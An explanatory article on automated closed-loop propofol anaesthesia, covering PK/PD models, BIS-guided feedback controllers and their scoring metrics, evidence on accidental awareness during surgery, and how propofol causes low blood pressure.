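# Automated propofol delivery: balancing awareness during surgery against overdose and low blood pressure

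## How does a machine decide how much propofol to give?

Propofol is a drug that anaesthetists inject into a vein to make a patient unconscious for surgery. It reached the European market in 1986 and has been the most common intravenous anaesthetic for about three decades. A patient given too little may be awake during the operation, while too much lowers blood pressure and may injure the brain and other organs. Anaesthetists normally control the dose by hand, watching the patient and turning the infusion up or down. A closed-loop system automates this. It measures an effect of the drug in the patient, sets the infusion from that measurement, and repeats until the operation ends.

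The machine usually relies on a depth index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A lower number means the patient is more deeply unconscious. If the number is too high, the machine gives more propofol, and if it is too low, less. This works roughly like a thermostat, but propofol takes minutes to act, and the same dose affects people very differently.

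### What propofol does, and what it leaves to other drugs

Propofol acts on nerve cells at the receptor for GABA, a chemical messenger that inhibits them. At low concentrations it strengthens the chloride current that GABA triggers, and at higher concentrations it opens the ion channel without GABA. Both effects make the cell less likely to fire. How this causes unconsciousness is still unclear. *Clinical Pharmacokinetics and Pharmacodynamics of Propofol* (Sahinovic, Struys and Absalom, 2018) attributes this partly to the lack of a generally accepted theory of consciousness. No device can therefore measure consciousness directly, and a machine has to set the dose using a signal that only tends to change with it.

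Propofol acts so quickly that patients asked to count backwards from ten as it goes in rarely get to four or three, according to *Metabolic Profiles of Propofol and Fospropofol*. It also weakens or stops breathing and abolishes the reflexes that protect the airway, so someone who can support breathing and keep the airway open has to be in the room, even when a machine controls the pump.

Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*, list pain relief and immobility as aims of general anaesthesia alongside unconsciousness, each with its own class of drug. Opioids such as fentanyl and remifentanil reduce the response to pain. Muscle relaxants block the signal from nerve to muscle, which makes it easier to insert a breathing tube and keeps the patient still. Relaxants do not cause unconsciousness, so a patient given plenty of relaxant and too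 little propofol could be awake and unable to move.

Opioids also reduce how much propofol a patient needs. Sahinovic and colleagues report that fentanyl lowers the propofol concentration at which patients stop responding to a spoken command by up to 40%, and the concentration at which they stop moving at the surgeon's first cut by up to 90%. Both effects level off at about 3 nanograms of fentanyl per millilitre. If a machine controls only propofol, the amount it should give therefore depends on how much opioid someone else decides to give.

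### From a dose to a concentration

The simplest way to set the dose is by body weight. For healthy adults under 55, the package insert recommends 2 to 2.5 mg/kg for induction, the first minutes in which the patient loses consciousness, given in steps of 40 mg every ten seconds. For maintenance, the rest of the operation, it recommends 6 to 12 mg/kg per hour. A 70 kg patient would receive 140 to 175 mg for induction and then 420 to 840 mg an hour. These figures are only a rough guide, and the anaesthetist has to adjust the dose to the patient's response.

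In target-controlled infusion (TCI), the anaesthetist chooses a concentration, say 3 mg per litre, and the pump works out the infusion rate that should produce it. Most countries have such pumps; the United States was the main exception when Sahinovic and colleagues wrote. The pump calculates the concentration from a PK/PD model instead of measuring it. The model is a set of equations for how the drug spreads through and leaves the body (pharmacokinetics) and what effect a given concentration has (pharmacodynamics).

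The pharmacokinetic half of the model usually has three compartments, which behave like connected tanks. Propofol enters the central compartment, roughly the blood and the organs with the most blood flow, and in the model it leaves the body only from there. It also flows back and forth between the central compartment and the other two. One of these fills within minutes. The other, which represents fat and other tissue with little blood flow, is very large and takes hours to fill. Authors differ on which organs belong in which compartment, but this hardly matters because modellers choose the volumes and flow rates to reproduce measured blood concentrations, not to match anatomy.

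The Marsh model, one of the two that dominated practice for two decades, gives the central compartment a volume of 0.228 litres per kilogram. Each minute, about 12% of the drug in that compartment leaves the body, another 11% moves to the fast compartment and 4% to the slow one. To hold 3 mg/l just after the loading dose, the pump has to replace all three losses, which takes about 11 mg/kg per hour. Once the other two compartments are full, it has to replace only what the body clears, about 5 mg/kg per hour. A fixed infusion rate would be too low at the start or too high by the end, so a TCI pump calculates the rate automatically and tapers it continuously.

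Blood is not where propofol works, however. Modellers add a small "effect site", standing for the brain, whose concentration Ce chases the blood concentration Cp:

dCe/dt = ke0 × (Cp − Ce)

The constant ke0 sets how quickly the effect-site concentration catches up with the blood concentration. Sahinovic and colleagues give a half-time of 2.5 minutes for the hypnotic effect. If the blood concentration jumps from 3 to 4 mg/l and stays there, the effect-site concentration reaches 3.5 mg/l after 2.5 minutes and 3.75 mg/l after 5. Blood pressure falls more slowly, with a half-time of 5 minutes in young patients and up to 10 in the elderly. The hypnotic half-time is itself uncertain, since the ke0 that Khodaei and colleagues quote corresponds to only 1.5 minutes.

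The dose calculation relies on population averages, which differ between models. For a 70 kg adult, the Marsh model uses a central volume of 16 litres. The Schnider model, its long-time alternative, uses 4.27 litres for every adult. A pump set to reach 3 mg/l in the blood would start with 48 mg under the Marsh model and 13 mg under the Schnider model. Both models perform acceptably in daily practice, probably partly because anaesthetists watch their patients closely.

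The newer Eleveld model has become the default in many modern pumps. It draws on thirty studies and more than 15,000 measured concentrations, from patients ranging from newborns to the very old. *Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion with the Eleveld Model* (Chatzistavridis, Gkiouliava and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of the model's predictions with the measured bispectral index (BIS), the most used commercial depth index, in 40 patients. The median error over the whole group was about −2 index points. For individual patients, the median error ran from −18.5 to +24.3, and in nearly half of them the typical error exceeded 10 points, half the width of the 40 to 60 band that anaesthetists aim for. The model describes patients well in general, but Chatzistavridis and colleagues conclude that no model can replace adjustment to the individual patient.

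### From a concentration to an effect

The pharmacodynamic half of the model is usually the Hill equation:

E = C^g / (EC50^g + C^g)

E is the effect as a fraction of its maximum, C is the effect-site concentration, EC50 is the concentration that gives half the maximal effect, and g is the steepness of the curve. A little more drug increases the effect greatly around EC50. It adds almost nothing at low concentrations, and little far above EC50 because the effect is already nearly complete. Surgical anaesthesia takes place on the steep middle part of the curve.

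Suppose, as an example with round numbers that describe no real patient, that the depth index equals 100 × (1 − E) and g is 2. The anaesthetist sets a TCI pump to 3 mg/l for three people who differ only in EC50, and the pump hits the target exactly.

| Illustrative patient | EC50 (mg/l) | Index at 3 mg/l | Concentrations that keep the index between 60 and 40 (mg/l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 | 31 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
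| Average | 3 | 50 | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Resistant | 4.5 | 69 | 3.7 to 5.5 |

The average patient is exactly at the depth the anaesthetist wants. The resistant patient, with a reading of 69, is too lightly anaesthetised for surgery, and the sensitive patient is well below the target band. The three concentration ranges in the last column meet end to end without overlapping, so no single concentration keeps any two of these patients comfortably inside the band. A better pharmacokinetic model would not help, because the example already assumes a perfect one.

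Sahinovic and colleagues give published EC50 values of 2.71 to 3.44 mg/l and a steepness between 1.47 and 2.96, but these are group estimates and don't show how much patients within each group differ. Khodaei and colleagues reproduce a table of twelve patients, often used to test controllers in simulation, whose EC50 ranges from 4.8 to 13.7 mg/l. Part of this nearly threefold difference comes from the curve-fitting. The patient with the highest EC50 also has a fitted maximal effect of 151 index points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Solving all twelve curves for an index of 50 gives concentrations from about 5 to 8.5 mg/l. This 1.7-fold spread is still wider than the average patient's whole range in the example.

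These values are also far above the published figure of about 3 mg/l, because EC50 depends on the model used to estimate it and on what else the patient has received. In *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018) cite an EC50 above 7 mg/l for depth of anaesthesia in patients aged 70 to 85 who had propofol alone, and note that the opioid in an ordinary anaesthetic lowers it substantially.

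*Potential for Reduction in Interpatient Variability of Propofol Target Concentrations*, by Schnider, Filipovic and Minto, analysed the largest set of real cases, 4,584 operations at a Swiss hospital in which anaesthetists adjusted a TCI pump to keep the BIS between 40 and 60. Half an hour after the first incision, 99% of the effect-site targets lay between 1 and 4 mg/l. Weight, age and sex together explained 11% of the variation, and age accounted for most of that. Some of the remaining variation is not biological, because the protocol accepted any index from 40 to 60, and the intensity of surgery and the amount of opioid will have differed too. Even so, the result limits how much a pump can work out in advance from the patient details entered into it.

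In the same records, patients with higher propofol concentrations had higher index values, as if more drug made people less unconscious. *The Drug Titration Paradox* (Schnider, Minto and Filipovic, 2021) attributes this to titration. Anaesthetists give more propofol to the patients who respond least, and these patients often still remain a little less deeply anaesthetised. A dose–response curve taken directly from such records will therefore slope in the wrong direction.

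### Once round the loop

With feedback, a controller does not need to know a patient's EC50 in advance. Of the three illustrative patients, the resistant one has an index of 69, so the controller raises the dose until the index comes down, at a concentration of about 4.5 mg/l. For the sensitive patient, it ends at about 2 mg/l.

The loop starts with a sensor on the forehead that picks up the EEG, which a monitor converts into the index. The BIS algorithm is proprietary, but *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* gives the customary reading of its output: 70 to 90 for moderate sedation, 60 to 69 for deep sedation, 40 to 59 for general anaesthesia, and below 40 for a still deeper state. (A later section covers how electrical interference and some other drugs can distort the number.) The controller compares the index with a target chosen by a clinician, often 50,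 and computes a new dose. The pump delivers it, the drug reaches the brain, and the EEG changes. The index also changes as the surgeon cuts, pulls and pauses.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, describe one such machine, the Chinese CONCERT-CL. It collects a BIS value every five seconds and averages the values over three minutes, so that a brief disturbance does not change the dose. It sorts the average into one of several levels, each with its own propofol concentration, and passes that concentration to a TCI pump as the new target. If the BIS stays outside 45 to 55 for about three minutes, the system shifts the concentrations assigned to the levels, in effect re-estimating how sensitive the patient is to propofol. The pump still uses a PK/PD model, and the feedback corrects for the model's errors.

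In that trial's comparison group, anaesthetists used the same TCI pump and BIS monitor but changed the propofol target by hand. Engineers call this "open-loop" control, although the anaesthetist closes the loop. The machine changed the target an average of 31.6 times an hour, compared with 6.8 times for the anaesthetists. In both groups, anaesthetists used their own judgement to decide how much opioid to give.

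A feedback controller can correct the dose only after the index has moved off target. If the index jumps at the first incision, a three-minute average takes three minutes to register the whole jump, and once the blood concentration has risen, the brain takes another two and a half minutes to get halfway to it. A controller that keeps increasing the dose during this delay will give too much. It can then stop the pump but can't remove the drug, a limitation that Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues (2026) call "unilateral control" in *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*. A slower controller avoids this overshoot but leaves the patient too lightly anaesthetised for longer. Much of the difference between controller designs is in how they balance these two risks.

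Induction is the hardest part, because the controller has no data yet on how the patient responds, and patients vary widely in speed. In *Association of Polymorphisms in Pharmacogenetic Candidate Genes with Propofol Susceptibility*, the fastest patient took 0.55 minutes to go under and the slowest took 10.97. If there is no effect after two minutes, the patient may be resistant to the drug, or may be slow to respond and already have been given enough. With CONCERT-CL, the anaesthetist chose the first target.

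### How to score a controller

Researchers need numbers to compare controllers, and nearly all of them use the same handful. The easiest to grasp is time in range, the share of the operation during which the index stays within a chosen band, usually 40 to 60. The others start from the performance error, the distance of each reading from the target as a percentage of the target:

performance error = 100 × (index − target) / target

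With a target of 50, a reading of 60 is an error of +20% and a reading of 45 an error of −10%. For each patient one then computes:

- median performance error (MDPE), the middle value of all the errors with their signs, which shows whether the patient was on the whole too light or too deep;
- median absolute performance error (MDAPE), the middle value of the errors without their signs, which shows how far off a typical reading was;
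- wobble, the median distance of the errors from that patient's own MDPE, which shows how much the index swung about;
- global score, which is MDAPE plus wobble, divided by the fraction of time in range. Lower is better.

Liu and colleagues' automated group averaged an MDPE of −5.3%, an MDAPE of 10.1%, a wobble of 8.0%, 84% of the time in range and a global score of 22.2. This means a typical reading was about 5 index points from the target, and patients tended to be 2 or 3 points deeper than the target.

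Each of these measures can look good despite a problem. Time in range counts 61 the same as 90, and 39 the same as 10. Opposite errors cancel in MDPE, so a patient who spends half the operation at 30 and half at 70 has an MDPE of zero. MDAPE ignores direction, so a patient always at 40 gets the same 20% as one always at 60, although the first risks too much drug and the second too little. Wobble is zero for any constant index, including a constant 20. The global score has all of these problems, and two controllers can also get the same score for quite different reasons.

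The most important weakness for safety is the use of medians. If a controller holds the index at exactly 50 for 114 minutes of a two-hour operation, but the index is at 80 for the other six, the patient may well be awake for those six minutes. Time in range is still 95%. Because more than half of the errors are zero, MDPE, MDAPE and wobble are all zero, and so is the global score. Zero is the best possible score, far better than the 22.2 that a real machine achieved in a successful trial. If the index were at 80 for twenty minutes instead of six, only the time in range would change.

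Averaging over patients can also hide an episode. The automated group in Liu and colleagues spent 4.2% of maintenance above 60, or about eight minutes of an average 199-minute operation. The percentage would be the same whether every patient spent scattered seconds above 60 or a few patients spent long periods there.

Engineers in the field have complained about this for years. *Clinical Assessment of Control Performance in Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, a conference abstract, compares two maintenance recordings with the same MDAPE of 12.6, although one is clearly preferable by the clinical standard of staying between 40 and 60. It also tries the integrated absolute error, which counts every deviation, however short, but the two recordings still scored almost the same, at 6.62 and 6.78. In *Assessing Control Performance in Closed-loop Anesthesia*, Soltesz, Dumont and Ansermino (2013) propose scoring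 induction and maintenance separately, and looking for outliers directly instead of relying on an overall score to reveal them. For a patient, the useful figures would be the longest unbroken spell above 60 and the longest below 40, in the worst case as well as the average one. Even those would describe only the index, so a controller that kept the monitor at 50 would score perfectly on every measure here even if the patient were awake.

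## How often do patients wake during surgery, and what makes under-dosing likely?

Accidental awareness is consciousness during intended general anaesthesia, with or without later memory of it. Published rates range from one patient in three to fewer than one in 20,000, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

Some patients can follow an instruction, such as squeezing a hand, while the anaesthetist believes they are unconscious. These patients perceive their surroundings, a state researchers call connected consciousness to distinguish it from the disconnected consciousness of a dream. Nearly all of them remember nothing afterwards. Other patients may be conscious but not respond, perhaps because they are too drowsy to act on the words, and researchers currently have no way to count them. Much less often, patients can later describe something from the operation, such as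 a voice, pain or being unable to move. This is called explicit recall, and it is what most people mean by waking during surgery.

Anaesthetics impair memory at lower doses than those that cause unconsciousness. Volunteers under light sedation can hold a conversation and later not remember it. A patient who remembers nothing may therefore have been awake during surgery.

### Asking during the operation

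Most patients who receive a muscle relaxant cannot signal that they are awake. The review *General Anesthesia* describes the isolated forearm technique for detecting awareness in these patients. Before injecting the relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff on one upper arm until it cuts off the blood supply. The relaxant cannot reach the muscles beyond the cuff, so an awake patient can still move that hand when asked.

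*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports the ConsCIOUS-1 study, which used the technique on 260 adults at six sites during routine anaesthesia. Researchers gave the command just after intubation, the insertion of the breathing tube, which is a strong stimulus. Twelve patients (4.6%) responded, and five of them squeezed again to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything. Responders were 39 years old on average, and non-responders were 51.

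ConsCIOUS-2 studied 338 patients aged 18 to 40 in ten hospitals, and 37 (11%) responded to commands during general anaesthesia. Nearly half of those who responded signalled pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Nobody remembered the commands, though one patient clearly recalled the surgery. Among women, 13% responded, compared with 6% of men. The university's description of women as three times more likely to respond is a loose reading of an odds ratio of 2.7.

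In the second study, researchers read patients a nonsense statement as well as the command, to check whether movements were answers. Thirteen patients moved only after the command, and four moved only after the nonsense statement. Some of the movements were therefore probably not answers, and 11% may be somewhat too high for this point in the anaesthetic. Both studies tested patients only in the minutes around intubation, so neither gives a rate for a whole operation.

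Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, pooled 22 studies with 1,131 patients and found a response in 35% of the patients. That figure is a poor guide to current practice because many of the studies were of Caesarean sections, for which anaesthetists traditionally kept the dose low to protect the baby. Two anaesthetists who did not know the results judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens too light.

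### Asking afterwards

Researchers mostly measure explicit recall with the Brice interview, a short set of questions dating from 1970. The interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking, and anything in between, including dreams. Researchers often repeat it up to three times over a month because some memories surface late. Studies using the interview have fairly consistently found recall in one or two patients per 1,000 over several decades.

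The 5th National Audit Project (NAP5) relied on patients to report awareness themselves. For a year, hospitals across the United Kingdom and Ireland passed on every new report that a patient made to staff, and a panel judged each one. A separate survey estimated the number of general anaesthetics in the UK at about 2.8 million a year. *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, by Cook and Pandit, counts 141 reports as certain, probable or possible, a rate of one in 19,600 anaesthetics. The rate falls to one in 25,000 if only the certain and probable cases are included, and rises to one in 6,500 if all 471 first contacts with the project are taken as genuine, which is still well below the Brice rate.

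| How researchers looked for awareness | Anaesthetics | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Command just after intubation, ages 18 to 40 (ConsCIOUS-2) | 338 | 1 in 9 |
| Command just after intubation, all adults (ConsCIOUS-1) | 260 | 1 in 22 |
| Brice interview after surgery | many studies | 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Patients' own reports (NAP5) | about 2.8 million | 1 in 19,600 |

Memory mainly explains the difference between the second and third rows. The 20- to 40-fold difference between the third and fourth is harder to explain. Cook and Pandit suggest that a patient might tell an interviewer and nobody else because the experience was either too trivial to mention or too traumatic. There is some evidence for both. About a third of patients whom the Brice interview identifies report pain or distress, compared with about half in NAP5, which suggests that many of the unreported episodes are mild. One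 patient with a positive interview found the episode so trivial that he did not want to discuss it. But NAP5 also received reports from people who had avoided anything to do with the event for decades.

Either method could be wrong. Awareness is so rare that if interviews wrongly identified one patient in 1,000, those errors could account for half or more of the cases found. Audits can miss cases, because a report reaches them only if the patient tells someone and that person passes it on. *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness* reports that staff at a large hospital group had recorded only seven cases in 647,000 general anaesthetics, about one in 92,000. In *Detection method of intraoperative awareness*, a randomised comparison in 2,112 patients, the Brice interview detected awareness better than routine quality-control questions did.

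Estimates also depend on which phases of anaesthesia are counted. The review *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* excludes the time before anaesthesia is complete and the time when the patient is meant to be waking. NAP5 included both periods, and they produced most of its cases. Of the reports that the panel could place, 47% concerned induction, 18% emergence, and only about a third maintenance. Good closed-loop control during maintenance, the long middle phase of an operation, therefore addresses the smaller part of the problem.

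### Why paralysis hides it

Patients who are too lightly anaesthetised usually move, cough or breathe against the ventilator, and the anaesthetist gives more drug. A muscle relaxant removes all of these signs. Heart rate and blood pressure may still rise, but not reliably. In ConsCIOUS-1, only half of the patients who responded to the command showed such signs of stress.

In NAP5, patients had received a muscle relaxant in 46% of general anaesthetics and in 93% of the awareness reports. Cook and Pandit put the rate of reports at one in 8,200 with a relaxant and one in 135,900 without. Relaxants may not explain all of this seventeenfold difference, because the operations that need them differ in other ways. The rate without a relaxant also rests on only 11 cases. Still, relaxants plausibly contribute, because a patient who can move gets more anaesthetic before the episode has lasted long.

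Relaxants can also outlast the anaesthetic, which is a common problem outside the operating theatre according to *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder*, a trial protocol. It estimates that 3.3 to 7.4% of surviving patients given a relaxant in emergency departments remember being paralysed, and it lists longer-acting relaxants as a critical risk.

Most episodes are short, but a short episode can do lasting harm. *The 5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014) reports that 75% of the experiences lasted under five minutes, but 51% of patients were distressed at the time and 41% suffered longer-term harm. The Royal College of Anaesthetists, which jointly ran the audit, describes experiences ranging from trivial to something like torture. Some patients thought they were dying. The percentages apply to patients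 who came forward, and would probably be lower among all patients who remember being awake.

Paralysis seems to cause more psychological harm than pain. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, suggests that patients recognise pain, while being unable to move is new to them. Some described it as entombment and later developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Pandit says that psychological trauma occurred only in patients who had received relaxants. NAP5 had too few cases among patients without relaxants to establish this, but it does support a strong link between relaxants and trauma.

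### How a patient ends up with too little propofol

Under-dosing happens when too little drug reaches the patient or when the patient needs more than the usual amount. A closed-loop system can in principle correct the second problem, but not the first.

With an inhaled anaesthetic, a monitor measures the concentration in every breath the patient exhales, so staff can quickly detect an empty vaporiser. There is no equivalent routine measurement for propofol. If the line disconnects, the pump keeps displaying a concentration calculated as if the drug were still reaching the vein, and surgical drapes may hide the disconnection.

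In Cook and Nimmo, in *Total intravenous anaesthesia*, the NAP5 chapter on the subject, 11 certain or probable cases from operating theatres involved propofol infusions alone:

- In four, the intended dose never arrived. Two cannulas failed or leaked into the surrounding tissue, one anaesthetist put the propofol and remifentanil syringes in each other's pumps, and one forgot to connect the propofol before giving the relaxant.
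- In another four, the timing was wrong. Two patients were paralysed before they lost consciousness, and two woke while the relaxant was still working.
- The remaining three had non-standard dosing, such as propofol and remifentanil mixed in one syringe.

Cook and Nimmo list other faults that have occurred. Propofol comes in 1% and 2% strengths, and a pump set for 2% but loaded with 1% delivers half the intended dose. If the propofol shares a cannula with a drip, it can flow backwards up the drip tubing. A closed clamp, a flat battery or an empty syringe stops the infusion, although modern pumps usually sound an alarm for these. During two MRI scans, pumps alarmed and stopped, probably because of the resistance of the long tubing into the scanner.

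*Awareness during TIVA*, from the British patient-safety group SALG, describes a case in which the infusion line became disconnected during surgery. The BIS rose, and it kept rising after the anaesthetist increased both propofol and remifentanil. This led the anaesthetist to find the disconnection, but the patient later remembered being awake. An automated controller would also have increased the dose, and the extra propofol would not have reached the patient. To help, the controller would have had to detect that the BIS was not responding as it should and alert staff. SIVA, the British society for intravenous anaesthesia, recommends simpler precautions: locking connectors, valves against backflow, one strength of propofol in the department, and a cannula that stays visible wherever practical.

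Outside theatre, the most common cause of awareness was an infusion rate set too low. Anaesthetists used fixed-rate infusions, sometimes without a loading dose. Several patients received 10 ml of 1% propofol an hour, which is 100 mg an hour. The package insert's maintenance range for a 70 kg adult starts at 420 mg an hour. Without a loading dose, propofol also takes a long time to reach even the low concentration that such a rate can sustain. These patients were on their way to intensive care or a scanner, often still paralysed, and none had a monitor for depth of anaesthesia.

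Several of these patients were under-dosed during the change from one anaesthetic to another. A single induction dose of propofol begins to wear off within minutes as the drug moves out of the blood into other tissues. If the anaesthetist then changes to an inhaled drug, its concentration has to build up while that of the propofol falls, and a difficult intubation can prolong this period. The same can happen when a propofol infusion replaces the gas at the end of surgery. In ConsCIOUS-2, patients who received anaesthetic continuously between induction and intubation had less than half the odds of responding to command. An advantage of intravenous anaesthesia is that one infusion can run from induction to the end of surgery, which avoids a gap between drugs provided the infusion reaches the patient.

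Some patients need more anaesthetic, like the resistant patient in the earlier example, and anaesthetists get no warning of this. NAP5 found no explanation for a quarter of the cases of awareness that arose during maintenance. Cook and Pandit cite an analysis of 26,490 trial patients in which those with a history of awareness were five times as likely to experience it as those without. Inherited resistance could explain this, but so could repeated operations of the same risky kind.

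### Is intravenous anaesthesia riskier than gas?

In NAP5, awareness appeared to be more common with intravenous anaesthesia. Target-controlled propofol accounted for 5.3% of anaesthetics begun in theatre but 10.3% of the awareness cases there. Cook and Nimmo attribute much of the excess to errors and poor technique, and see little sign that the pumps' pharmacokinetic models lead to underdosing. The panel judged 19 of the 25 intravenous cases it assessed for preventability to be preventable. Linassi and colleagues found a larger difference using the isolated forearm technique. Their pooled estimate was that 48% of patients responded during maintenance with intravenous anaesthesia, compared with 18% with inhaled anaesthesia. But the intravenous figure comes from only 192 patients under six regimens, four of which the reviewers had judged too light.

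Randomised trials should give a fairer comparison. *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery* (Jhanji, Booth and colleagues, 2026) reports a large one, VITAL, in which 2,508 patients aged 50 or over had major surgery in 49 British hospitals. Staff asked about awareness with a modified Brice interview on days 3 and 30. They found two certain or probable cases, both among the 1,253 patients on propofol, a rate of one in 627, which is in line with earlier Brice studies. If both types of anaesthetic carried an equal risk of awareness, two cases would still fall in the same group half the time, so this result can't show which carries the greater risk. Staff also used a depth monitor in 91% of operations with propofol, against 50% with inhaled anaesthetic.

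The American THRIVE trial is larger, with a planned 13,000 patients, but has no published results yet. According to its registry entry at UCSF, its aim is to test whether intravenous anaesthesia raises the risk of awareness by no more than 0.2 percentage points. This margin is generous for such a rare event, because a rise from one to two patients per 1,000 would double the usual rate and still fall within it.

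### Does a depth monitor prevent awareness?

The main evidence on this question comes from three trials in patients at high risk of awareness, and their results seem to contradict one another. In B-Aware, which Myles and colleagues published in 2004, anaesthetists either used the BIS to guide the dose or gave routine care without it. Two of 1,225 patients in the BIS group had awareness with recall, compared with 11 of 1,238 in the routine care group. The effect is large but rests on only 13 cases, and one more in the BIS group would have made the result no longer statistically significant by the usual threshold.

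Avidan and colleagues then ran B-Unaware (2008), with about 2,000 patients, and BAG-RECALL (2011), with about 6,000. This time, anaesthetists in the comparison group had an alarm that sounded when the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath left a set range. B-Unaware found two definite cases in each group. BAG-RECALL found seven with the BIS and two with the gas alarm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

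So the BIS did better than ordinary care but no better than a gas alarm. These findings are compatible because the alarm already catches a common cause of awareness, an anaesthetic that someone has forgotten to turn on or has set too low. The 2019 Cochrane review of the BIS, by Lewis and colleagues, found the same pattern in a larger set of trials. Compared with clinical signs alone, BIS guidance cut the odds of awareness by 64%, from roughly nine patients per 1,000 to three. Compared with guidance by exhaled gas, it made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.13, confidence interval 0.56 to 2.26). The reviewers rated the certainty of both findings as low.

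For propofol, the relevant trials are those comparing BIS with clinical signs, because there is no exhaled-gas alarm. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in a Chinese trial published in 2011, in which all 5,228 patients had intravenous anaesthesia. They confirmed awareness in 4 of 2,919 patients with BIS guidance and 15 of 2,309 without. The unequal group sizes call for some caution, but the result agrees with B-Aware. The trial is the best evidence that monitoring BIS prevents awareness under propofol, although people rather than automated controllers adjusted the dose.

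The benefit of monitoring also depends on the target. In the pooled forearm studies, 57% of patients whose anaesthetists followed a monitor responded during maintenance, compared with 19% of the others. High BIS targets help explain this difference. One study kept the BIS between 60 and 70, above the usual surgical range. Another aimed for 55 to 60, just inside the range, and 16 of 22 patients on intravenous anaesthesia still responded to command. Two of those 16 later recalled surgery.

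Even a lower index reading does not guarantee that a patient is unconscious. In ConsCIOUS-1, the responders' index averaged 54 before intubation and 52 after it, close to the 50 that many closed-loop systems aim for. The non-responders averaged 42 and 43, but the two groups' readings overlapped so much that no single cut-off would have separated them. One of the seven patients in the hospital group's records remembered the operation despite an adequate dose, no technical fault and an index that suggested sufficient depth throughout.

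## What harm does too much propofol do?

Giving every patient extra propofol would prevent some cases of awareness, but it would cause other harm. Too much propofol delays waking and stops breathing, although a ventilator breathes for the patient during surgery. Very long infusions at high doses, mostly in intensive care, have occasionally caused a metabolic collapse that can be fatal. In an ordinary operation, the main concerns are low blood pressure (hypotension) and anaesthesia that is deeper than necessary. The two often occur together, but they may do different kinds of harm, and researchers have tested them in separate trials.

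### How propofol lowers blood pressure

Blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow:

mean arterial pressure = cardiac output × vascular resistance + central venous pressure

Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in mmHg. It depends on cardiac output, which is the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute, and on how strongly the arteries resist flow. It also depends on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins just before the heart, but this is usually small. MAP therefore falls if the arteries relax or the heart pumps less.

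Sympathetic nerves normally keep the blood vessels partly constricted, and propofol reduces their activity. *Strong Early Phase Parasympathetic Inhibition Followed by Sympathetic Withdrawal During Propofol Induction* describes an experiment in which researchers infused propofol into the main artery of the upper arm. The forearm vessels hardly reacted, even though the local concentration was high enough for anaesthesia. This suggests that propofol relaxes vessels mainly through the nervous system rather than by acting directly on their walls.

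Propofol relaxes the veins as well as the arteries. The veins hold about 70% of the blood, but only the part of that volume that stretches their walls helps push blood back to the heart. When the veins widen, the same volume stretches them less, so less blood returns and the heart has less to pump.

A reflex normally limits a fall in blood pressure. Sensors in the large arteries detect the lower pressure, and the nervous system speeds up the heart and tightens the vessels. Propofol suppresses this reflex, so the heart speeds up less than it normally would, according to *Thiopental Versus Propofol in Combination with Remifentanil*.

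Researchers disagree about whether propofol lowers blood pressure mainly by relaxing the arteries or the veins. Saugel, Bebert and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms contributing to hypotension after anesthetic induction with sufentanil, propofol, and rocuronium*, followed 92 mostly healthy patients with an average age of 36. After propofol, mean arterial pressure fell by 23 mmHg (24%) from an average of 96. Vascular resistance fell by almost the same proportion and cardiac output did not change, so relaxed arteries explain the whole fall in these patients. The unchanged cardiac output also counts against a weakened heart muscle as the cause, although propofol does weaken the heart in animal experiments.

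Zucker, Kagan and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in mean systemic filling pressure as an estimate of hemodynamic response*, found the opposite in 15 patients with a median age of 66. MAP again fell by just over a fifth, from 100 to 78 mmHg, but cardiac output fell by 21% and resistance stayed the same. The researchers also stopped blood flow in the arm with an upper-arm cuff and measured the pressure once it was equal in the arteries and veins. This pressure, an estimate of what drives blood back to the heart, fell from 25 to 17 mmHg. The heart rate dropped slightly instead of rising to compensate.

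The conflicting results may be due to the difference in age or in the drugs used, since Saugel and colleagues gave an opioid just before the propofol, while Zucker and colleagues had stopped theirs. Both groups also estimated cardiac output from the shape of the arterial pulse, a method that becomes less reliable when vessels relax. Both favour treatment with vasopressors, drugs that constrict blood vessels, but Zucker and colleagues would combine them with fluid in patients whose hearts respond to it.

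### Why the fall is worst after induction

*Hemodynamic effects of propofol* reports that 15.7% of more than 25,000 patients had a systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) below 90 mmHg. Staff recorded 77% of these episodes within ten minutes of induction. Saugel and colleagues found a MAP below 65 mmHg in 29% of their young patients shortly after giving them propofol. The true proportion was probably higher, because they excluded 14 patients who had needed a vasopressor.

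Induction requires a large dose in a short time, which produces a high peak concentration before surgery has begun to raise blood pressure. Garraza-Obaldia, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmacodynamic Model of the Hemodynamic Effects of Propofol and Remifentanil*, estimated how much surgery raises blood pressure, using data from 77 women having gynaecological procedures. In their model, the start of a hysteroscopy, an examination of the inside of the womb, typically raises MAP by 28 mmHg, and half of the effect is gone after 33 minutes. In their simulations, the risk of hypotension was highest after induction and again at the end of surgery, when the drug was still present but the surgical stimulus had stopped. The ventilator can lower blood pressure further by raising the pressure in the chest, which hinders the return of blood to the heart.

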